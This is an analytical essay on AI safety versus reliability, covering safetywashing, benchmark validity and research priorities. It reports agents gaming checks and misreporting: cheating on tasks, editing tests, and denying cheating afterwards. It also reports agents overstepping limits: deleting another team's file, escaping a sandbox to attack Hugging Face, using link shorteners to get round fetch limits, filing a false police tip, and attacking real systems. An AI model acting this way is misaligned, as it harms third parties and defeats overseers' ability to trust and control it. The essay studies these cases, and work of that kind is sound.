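Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Their first reply is that if a safety problem shrinks as models get better, developers will probably reduce it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse. This is a sensible argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the improvement isn't real. It also assumes that the trend will continue, and the hospital has to treat patients with the models available now.

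Their other reply is that a model can improve on one kind of risk while total risk grows. The hospital's new model invents fewer doses, but it may also provide more information about pathogens, and people outside the hospital can use it too. A lower hallucination rate can be good evidence that accidents will become rarer without being evidence about misuse. This reply is better because it applies even if accuracy is vital to safety.

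Ren and colleagues recommend that developers claim improved safety only when they have made "differential" progress, meaning that safety has improved more than the model's other properties. This seems too strict for the hospital, which would want to know that dosing errors had fallen whatever the cause. But it is about right for an unqualified claim that a model is "safer", since most people would take that to cover weapons as well as dosing errors.

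### A rising average and a more dangerous model

Combining accurate measurements can also give a misleading result. Suppose a company tests its old and new assistants on three properties, scores each property from 0 to 1, and publishes each assistant's average as its "safety score".

| | Old assistant | New assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
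| Tone | 0.70 | 0.83 | +0.13 |
| Instruction following | 0.55 | 0.88 | +0.33 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.86 | +0.14 |

The score rises from 0.72 to 0.86. But if the assistant helps whenever it doesn't refuse, it now helps with 14 percent of harmful requests instead of 10 percent. If 1,000 people ask it to write a scam, 140 will get one, up from 100. The harm might grow by more than 40 percent, because an assistant that follows instructions better will probably write better scams.

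The refusal rate could have fallen to 0.44 without the average dropping below the old assistant's score. The company would then be advertising an equally "safe" product that helped with 56 percent of harmful requests.

Giving refusal more weight helps only if the weight is very large. If tone and instruction following share the remaining weight equally, refusal needs more than 85 percent of the total before the new assistant scores lower than the old one. A score weighted that heavily adds little to the refusal rate, which the company could publish by itself.

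Google publishes no such average, and it has more or less conceded that tone doesn't belong in one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports that slight regressions in tone did not affect the model's overall safety. That seems right, and by the same reasoning, a slight improvement in tone wouldn't make a model safer.

### Asking a model what it would do

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good measure of safety, since a test that produced random numbers would have a low correlation too.

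Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that use questions about how a model would act in a described situation. One question in TrustLLM, a popular set of tests, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Almost any model that understands the question will choose the second option, so the answer is very weak evidence of what the model would do if it controlled real software.

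Their objection is that such tests lack construct validity, which means that a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have the same problem with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also behave like extraverts at parties. For AI, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue, the tests depend on two assumptions:

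- The model's answers match its behaviour when developers turn it into an agent, by connecting it to tools and memory.
- Its behaviour in some situations is a good guide to its behaviour in others.

They illustrate the first problem with a model that an AI company is about to replace. A questionnaire would explain the situation in a few sentences and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive a jumble of lunch plans, policy documents and emails, with the news of its replacement somewhere in the middle. Nobody would point out that copying itself was an option. The agent would have to notice the relevant facts, and it could act by running commands instead of picking an answer.

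MACHIAVELLI, which tests models on text adventure games, did well in Ren and colleagues' analysis because more capable models didn't score better on it. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count it among the questionnaire-style tests. It may therefore be hard to use for safetywashing and still be a bad guide to what agents do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that it is an open question whether answers predict an agent's behaviour. The practical alternative is to give agents real tasks and watch what they do.

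### What Gray Swan found when it watched agents work

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios set in 11 environments and ran each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing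 a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

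Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so one unusual scenario could account for most of the difference between Astra and the two Claude models, which each scored 4.1 percent. The margin of error puts Claude Opus 5.5's score between 1.2 and 7.8 percent. But one scenario can't explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Gemini must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8 percent.

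Google's published safety table for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't measure whether the model cheats or takes destructive actions. Its five rows cover only forbidden content, tone and unjustified refusals. An agent can delete another team's file while staying polite and writing nothing hateful. The model could cheat in every run or in none and still get the same five scores. Google does examine cheating in its long report on Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, so the company knows how to look for it.

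A model that cheats might look more reliable than an honest one. Suppose an agent gets 100 programming jobs, does 70 properly, and edits the tests to make another 20 appear finished. A company that checks only whether the tests pass will record a success rate of 90 percent. A rival agent that does 75 jobs properly and admits failure on the rest will score 75 percent, so the company will probably buy the agent that cheats.

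In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited widely used benchmarks of AI agents' abilities. They identified eight recurring flaws that let an agent raise its score without doing the task, and they say that frontier models exploit such flaws spontaneously. The audit wasn't about safety benchmarks, but its findings are a reason to be cautious about treating a high success rate as evidence of reliability, let alone safety.

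The US standards agency NIST explains that the habit can come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at training tasks. If exploiting a loophole also earns the reward, the model can learn to look for loopholes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, reports that several sources have seen exploits develop to involve more steps and more complex ones. A check that caught earlier cheating may therefore miss newer exploits.

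### How much weight can the cheating scores bear?

Britain's AI Security Institute, like Gray Swan, has found that models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. This supports Gray Swan's general finding but doesn't confirm its ranking.

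The ranking has weaknesses. It counts the runs in which an agent cheated, so a trivial shortcut weighs as much as a destructive one. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. This is a good reason to want another group to repeat the tests, though none of it suggests that the results are wrong. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

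A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's models could be the least likely to cheat on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and still do something like this under different conditions.

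Cheating rates might also correlate with capability, as TruthfulQA scores do. Newer models cheated less at two of the companies, with Claude Opus 5.5 cheating less than Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone with capability scores for Gray Swan's 20 models could test for a correlation by repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation. If it were high, critics of safetywashing would have to treat a falling cheating rate as sceptically as a falling hallucination rate. A lower cheating rate would still be useful to a company choosing an agent, for the same reason that the hospital wanted fewer invented doses.

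The models' ranking also changes with the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about cheating.

Good headings in a model card don't ensure good behaviour either. Gray Swan classifies reward hacking under loss of control, which is also one of the two axes of xAI's card for Grok 4.20. Yet Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, more than any of the four open-weight models. The card describes a different version of Grok, so Gray Swan's result doesn't contradict it. But a buyer who trusted Grok 4.7 because xAI wrote about loss of control would have chosen an agent that cheated about six times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

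## Should unreliable behaviour count as a safety problem?

Unreliable behaviour is a safety problem when it creates an unacceptable risk of harm. Most people in the debate would accept this, but they disagree about how severe the harm must be before the field of AI safety should deal with it. This criterion also doesn't settle what to call a fault that has hurt nobody yet, such as an AI agent getting round a restriction to finish a harmless task.

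### How severe must the harm be?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition of AI safety that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They argue that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both.

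They also expect a field defined this way to prevent more harm, because it would rank every project by how much harm it was likely to prevent. A field restricted to catastrophes would exclude some useful projects before comparing them. Work on catastrophes could still rank first if it was likely to prevent the most harm.

That argument is close to being true by definition, since nobody does better by ignoring good options. But in practice, researchers and funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent. They can count a chatbot's false statements every week, but they may never know that work on loss of control averted a disaster. Even if they tried to rank every project on merit, they could still drift towards work whose results they can count.

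Even this broad definition doesn't cover everything that companies have called safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject any definition broader than their own because it would include research that doesn't aim to prevent harm, leaving the field with nothing to unify it. A company therefore can't use their argument to justify treating a score for tone as a safety measure.

Their definition depends on researchers' aims, which makes it easy to satisfy. Suppose two teams use the same technique to halve a chatbot's factual errors, one to protect patients and the other to please film fans. Only the first team would be doing safety research, but the second could qualify by stating a safety aim in its introduction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make much the same complaint about the narrower definition, under which two papers could report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems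 would qualify.

A narrower definition reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes. In one quoted example from 2020, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that the key concern was AI that is much more intelligent than humans and has goals that conflict with ours.

There is a good practical case for keeping a separate word for unreliable behaviour. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, whereas a company whose chatbot invents refunds will hear from its customers within days and lose money until it fixes the fault. The investor Mike Solana, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, called the mixing of existential risk with lesser problems a "purposeful confusion of terms". According to the article, the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

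But under the catastrophic definition, a medical chatbot that killed a few hundred people a year might not be a safety problem, and safety engineers would reject that. This narrow definition can also serve companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a developer could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of the products it sells now, which would also be safetywashing.

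### Was reliability always part of safety?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a review of published research to argue that robustness and reliability have long been central to the field. They searched two databases of academic papers for work that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them.

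They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training labels were wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which included systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with a few papers on existential risk. One of the two papers they chose to represent another type, "lack of control enforcement", describes the method behind InstructGPT, which uses human feedback to train language models to follow instructions.

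This result is partly due to the search terms, which included "robust" and so favoured research on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reduced the problem by dropping papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, but they also left out most preprints, much of the companies' own research, and the online forums where people discuss catastrophic risk. Their search closed on 1 November 2023. The review is good evidence that reliability is a large and established part of peer-reviewed safety research, but much weaker evidence about its share of the whole field.

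A count of papers can't support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's suggestion that existential risk may have overshadowed this work either, because it doesn't measure attention. They worry that identifying the field with existential risk will put off researchers who doubt the predictions and create resistance to safety measures in general, but they don't want to play down the risk itself.

The definition of AI safety can easily lose its connection to harm. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI safety, which it described as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. That description doesn't mention harm, and a product manager could adopt it unchanged. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents wanted the field to have a higher priority, up from 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey, though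 the paper notes that different definitions may explain the increase.

### Borrowed words

A company can also use safety engineers' vocabulary without accepting their standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from risk thresholds, the amount of risk a society is willing to bear. Engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems by thresholds established in the first risk analyses for nuclear systems, during the Cold War. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, think the public should have a say in setting them, and the paper's full title describes the existing ones as "weakened".

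Their point about thresholds applies to hallucination scores. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one dangerous dose in a million prescriptions. A developer cuts its model's rate of dangerous doses from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 and announces that the model is twice as safe. The rate is still 500 times the hospital's limit. Without a threshold, readers can tell that the model has improved but not whether anybody should use it. The same is true of scores for more serious dangers, including the percentage-point changes Google publishes for forbidden content.

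The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks by cause, which avoids the question of severity. The 2025 edition, whose reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as civil society groups, therefore classed both reliability issues and loss of control as malfunctions. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as examples of unreliability, and warns that agents increase the danger because people have less chance to intervene.

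Sorting failures by cause helps people prevent them, because a filter that blocks attackers won't stop a model from making things up. It is less useful for judging how much a failure matters, since an invented refund rule and an agent that nobody can shut down both count as malfunctions.

### A wrong dose, a lecture and an order to stop

If a chatbot hallucinates a drug dose and tells a nurse to give ten times the correct amount, the patient may die, and everyone except a strict believer in the catastrophic definition should call that a safety failure. A student who gets the same wrong answer from the chatbot in a practice quiz just loses a mark. So we can't decide whether hallucination in general belongs under safety, because it depends on who will act on the answer and whether anyone will check it first.

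A preachy refusal is usually neither, though a company that serves people in distress has a good reason to test for it.

When an agent is unreliable, that can be a safety problem. An agent tidying a mailbox might start deleting the wrong emails, then delete another 300 after the user types "stop". A test of instruction following would count this as one failure, the same as writing 210 words when the user asked for 200. An agent that obeyed 99 out of 100 instructions would score 99 percent whichever one it ignored.

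A user's order to stop limits the damage from all of an agent's other mistakes. The user might lose only a few emails to a badly confused agent that still stops when told. If the order fails, the loss depends on how long the agent keeps running. This isn't loss of control in the full sense if the user can easily end it by shutting the laptop, but it comes much closer if the agent is running on a company's server overnight, when nobody may be watching.

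### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic has published real cases that are hard to place. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
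- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, leaving the name and contact fields blank.

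Claude had seen nobody, so the tip was a kind of hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. It could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The same statement would have been harmless in a chat window, so the danger comes from Claude's ability to submit it.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. That seems plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organizations, partly at their request.

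Using link shorteners to get round a limit on web pages seems to have hurt nobody, and a product team might even admire the persistence. It is the most awkward case for anyone who defines safety by harm, because an agent that gets round one limit may do the same with a limit on payments. It makes more sense to judge a behaviour by the harm it could do in the most dangerous job the agent is likely to be given. By that standard, getting round restrictions is a safety problem even when the first example is trivial, but getting the year of a film wrong is not.

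### Error or deception?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out that English speakers tend to use "safety" for things that may be faulty, such as aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attack. It warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", but the institute has continued to study faults that can occur without an attacker, including cheating.

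AISI's July 2026 paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. It reports that every model cheated, based on another AI model's search of the records of the cybersecurity exercises. The true rates may be higher, since this monitor could miss cases.

Constantin reports that most of the models would not admit cheating, but AISI gives a more careful account of what they said afterwards. The models acknowledged their attempts inconsistently and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it.

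A denial of this kind isn't necessarily deception. The model may have misread the rules, and AISI allows for "genuine misunderstanding". It may also be giving whatever answer sounds best, with little connection to why it acted. In a few records, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Simple ignorance can't explain those cases, but they don't show that the model meant to mislead anyone.

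One way to tell an honest error from something worse is to correct the false belief and see whether the behaviour stops. Anthropic tried this in September 2026 on incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to "operational failures" because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was a simulation. If they believed that, they had made a factual mistake.

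Its researchers restarted the models partway through the exercises and changed the evidence in front of them. The results differed between models:

| Model | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It became more likely to mention real harm when the evidence of a real target was clearer, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |

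Opus 4.7 looks more like an agent that made a careless mistake. Mythos 5's mistake seems to have been convenient, since it doubted the evidence that would have required it to stop. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same material without the task history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

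Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and now describes the behaviour as misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. It still found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5's behaviour therefore falls somewhere between an honest error and deception, and many future cases may too. The revision also shows that it is dangerous to classify a failure as a reliability problem based on the model's own explanation.

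### Will future failures look like accidents?

Reliability engineering methods, such as repeated checks and backups, will prevent many AI failures if those failures are mostly random. But if failures come from a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal, the same checks may fail in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error is of each kind.

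They used a standard formula, in which error = bias² + variance. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Dividing variance by total error gives "error-incoherence", the random share of the error. Take three invented models that each recommend a dose many times, when the right dose is 10 mg:

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
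|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Model B | 6 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Model C | 10 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

A and B are equally dangerous to a patient who gets a single answer. But a hospital could correct B, though not A, by asking it many times and averaging the answers. Averaging four independent answers cuts B's variance from 16 to 4.

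Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and adapted the formula to each kind of task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

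The effect of size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of those errors shrank on easy questions and tended to grow on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point on a mathematical surface. As the models grew, they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

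From this, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. That supports the case for counting reliability as safety. Averaging over several attempts is a less promising fix, because an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and compare other attempts.

A high random share doesn't mean a model is more dangerous. Suppose a model does something harmful in 80 percent of runs, and we score harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The total error is 0.8, bias² is 0.64 and variance is 0.16, so the random share (variance divided by total error) is 20 percent. If the model improves and does harm in only 30 percent of runs, the random share rises to 70 percent, so the model counts as more "incoherent" even though it is much safer.

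Those percentages are close to real ones. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models roughly 30 percent. In AISI's own testing of Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even a rate of one run in five indicates a tendency rather than a freak event.

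This doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who give a reason to expect exceptions. They believe their tasks had no serious "reward misspecification", which means training a model towards a target that differs from what its makers want. Where the target is wrong, they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, so they think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. But nobody has shown that a wrong target explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic found no single cause, and the model's training didn't seem to reward biased reasoning directly.

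The comparison with industrial accidents is also less exact than it seems, because accidents can be systematic. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have shut off the engines every time it received the same false signal, yet the lander wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. A company could therefore see few signs of a hostile AI and still have failures that repeated checks won't catch.

### Four questions to ask about a failure

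A company deciding whether to report a failure as a safety problem can ask who it would harm, how badly, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a more capable model would avoid the failure. If the failure hasn't caused harm yet, the company should base its answers on the most dangerous task customers are likely to use the model for.

| Failure | Who is harmed? | How badly? | Can anyone reverse it? | Would more capability fix it? |
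|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a hospital | The patient | Injury or death | Often not | Probably in part |
| Invented refund rule | The customer | Usually some lost money | Yes, by paying | Probably in part |
| Preachy refusal to write malware | Nobody | No real harm | Nothing to reverse | It hardly matters |
| Agent ignores an order to stop | Anyone affected by the task | Depends on what it controls | Only with backups, if at all | Not by itself |
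| Agent cheats and reports success | Anyone relying on the result | Depends on the task | Only if someone notices | No clear sign of it |

The first three questions determine whether the failure is a safety problem. The wrong dose is a safety problem, and the preachy refusal isn't. The refund rule is a small one at most, but it grows with the number of customers affected. A small-claims tribunal can handle an error that costs one person $600, but the same error repeated to 100,000 people could cost them $60 million in total, and some of them won't be able to wait for a refund.

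Asking whether a more capable model would fail less often helps decide who should work on the problem. A "yes" suggests that ordinary product development will partly fix the failure, though it can still cause harm in the meantime. But AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall as models became more capable, and concluded that the way developers train a model has a large effect. A company's next model may therefore be more capable and still cheat.

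## Has reliability crowded out research on misuse, deception and loss of control?

Published papers do not establish whether work on reliability has crowded out research on misuse, deception and loss of control. Research on AI safety has grown very quickly, even in a count that excludes reliability. Papers on deception and loss of control are still rare, and nobody knows how many there would have been if companies had cared less about hallucination.

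"Crowding out" is a term from economics, where it usually refers to government borrowing that leaves less money for private investment. For reliability to crowd out other AI research, three things have to be true:

- The pool of effort is fixed, or nearly so, which means that a researcher who works on one problem is lost to another.
- Effort has moved towards reliability.
- There is less work on misuse, deception and loss of control than there would otherwise have been.

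The last of these is the hardest to test, because it compares the world with one that nobody can observe. Suppose a field publishes these numbers of papers:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 20 | 200 |
| Deception and loss of control | 10 | 40 |
| Deception and loss of control, as a share of both | 33% | 17% |

A critic could correctly say that the share has halved, and a company could correctly reply that the number has quadrupled, but neither figure shows whether reliability has crowded out the other research. That depends on how many papers on deception and loss of control the field would have published without the boom in reliability. If it would have published 60 instead of 40, the boom reduced the total by 20. If it would have published only 30, perhaps because work on hallucination funded shared tools and attracted new people, the boom increased the total by 10.

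### Is the pool fixed?

The amount of published AI research isn't fixed. The number of papers that five leading AI conferences accepted for their main programmes rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, according to Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). With eight times as many papers, these conferences can publish more on hallucination without publishing less on deception.

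Crowding out is more plausible inside one company over a year than across the whole field over a decade, because a safety team's staff and computing power are largely fixed in a given year. Evidence for it would have to come from staffing and budget data.

Khanbayov and Kurban also report that papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a conference on language technology, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. Papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. The new topic may have drawn researchers away from the old one. But some of those researchers are probably still working on translation, using language models, and describing their papers with different keywords, which can make a topic seem to shrink.

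Critics of existential-risk research make the same kind of argument in reverse. They say that focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts finite talent, funding and attention from harms that people already suffer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the "distraction argument". Anyone who rejects it because the pool of talent, funding and attention can grow should be equally doubtful of the claim that work on hallucination has diverted effort from loss of control.

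Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1 percent of collaborations in their author network stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If researchers rarely move between subjects, growth in one takes fewer people from the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study didn't compare reliability researchers with deception researchers, and new students and funders can still choose between those two subjects.

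### A study that found nearly the opposite problem

The most relevant evidence on companies comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

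A keyword search and an AI model picked out 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability. The model then used each paper's title and abstract to put it in exactly one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- safety of agents
- interpretability (explaining how models work inside)
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

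Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with one in eight of the universities'. The companies' papers were also cited more often, averaging 78 citations each against 22.

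The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and work in both areas was accelerating. To measure how much research dealt with products in use, the study ran a separate search for keywords in eight areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as hiring, misinformation, disclosure, behaviour, copyright and accuracy. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched any of the keywords.

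"Accuracy" here means hallucinations and coding errors. So Strauss and colleagues think companies publish too little about hallucination, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that reliability has crowded out other research. The two complaints partly overlap, because Strauss and colleagues also list persuasion and reward hacking as neglected subjects. They blame commerce, because a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products, and "x-risk" ideology, which they think draws attention to what a model might do in future and away from what products are doing now.

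The 4 percent is less damning than it seems because it is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI. These include papers on topics such as faster model training, where there is no particular reason to mention hospitals or copyright.

Two rows of the study's table are more useful for testing crowding out:

| Keywords | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | University papers | Share of 3,578 |
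|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: hallucinations, coding errors, factual errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Behaviour: persuasion, sycophancy, addictiveness, reward hacking | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

The companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Accuracy was the largest of the eight areas for the companies but only the fourth largest for the universities. The companies produced 24 of the 52 papers on accuracy, compared with the 16 or so we'd expect if both groups had published at the same rate. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, although a large gap is more likely to appear somewhere among eight areas than in one chosen beforehand. The gap is what we'd expect if commercial interests pulled research towards reliability.

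However, the companies did no worse than the universities on behaviour research. Universities have no chatbot to sell, so their work is a rough guide to what researchers study without commercial pressure. If work on accuracy had displaced work on persuasion and reward hacking, the companies should have fallen behind the universities.

That comparison is based on six company papers, and two more would have raised the companies' rate by a third. The keywords also fit the dispute poorly. A paper on calibration might never use the word "hallucination", and the search for behaviour didn't include deception, power-seeking or weapons. The database lacks the main InstructGPT paper, one of the most influential of the period, and has only OpenAI's announcement of it.

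The table also gives the share of papers in each area that the AI model classed as safety and reliability research, which was 55 percent for accuracy and 38 percent for behaviour. Nearly half the papers on hallucination fell outside that class, even though its name includes "reliability". Researchers who study hallucination evidently don't always present it as safety.

### One category for obedience and deception

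A deeper problem with the finding that companies concentrate on alignment is how broadly Strauss and colleagues defined that category. It includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. A paper on training a model to keep its answers to two paragraphs therefore goes into the same category as a paper on a model that lies to its developers.

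Suppose a company publishes ten alignment papers in one year, five on following instructions and five on deception. The next year it publishes 20, with 18 on following instructions and two on deception. The number of alignment papers has doubled, but the number on deception has fallen by more than half. This is the change that critics fear, and the study's categories would not show it, nor would they show a shift in the opposite direction.

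The mixture reflects the broad definition of alignment that researchers have used since Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", not carelessness. Because the term's meaning is disputed, counting papers labelled "alignment" can't show whether alignment has come to mean product quality.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an older study with finer categories, reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse.

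| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models built to show misbehaviour) | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of several AIs together | 0 | 0% |
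| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The largest category, human feedback, accounts for 39 percent of the papers and mixes product improvement with research on loss of control, just as the alignment category does. It includes the method behind InstructGPT, which made chatbots much more useful. It also includes "debate", in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and other ways to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. Those methods are meant for AI that might otherwise escape human control. The breakdown therefore supports the critics less than it first appears to, even though only seven papers dealt directly with power-seeking, honesty or model organisms.

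Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies gain from each kind of research, considering reputation, compliance with regulation, and whether the work makes products more useful. They judged that companies gain a lot from training on human feedback, since it makes a chatbot both less offensive and more helpful. They saw less to gain from research on power-seeking, because most of the danger lies in the future and customers give little credit for reducing it now. A system that pursues its goals less persistently may also be worth less.

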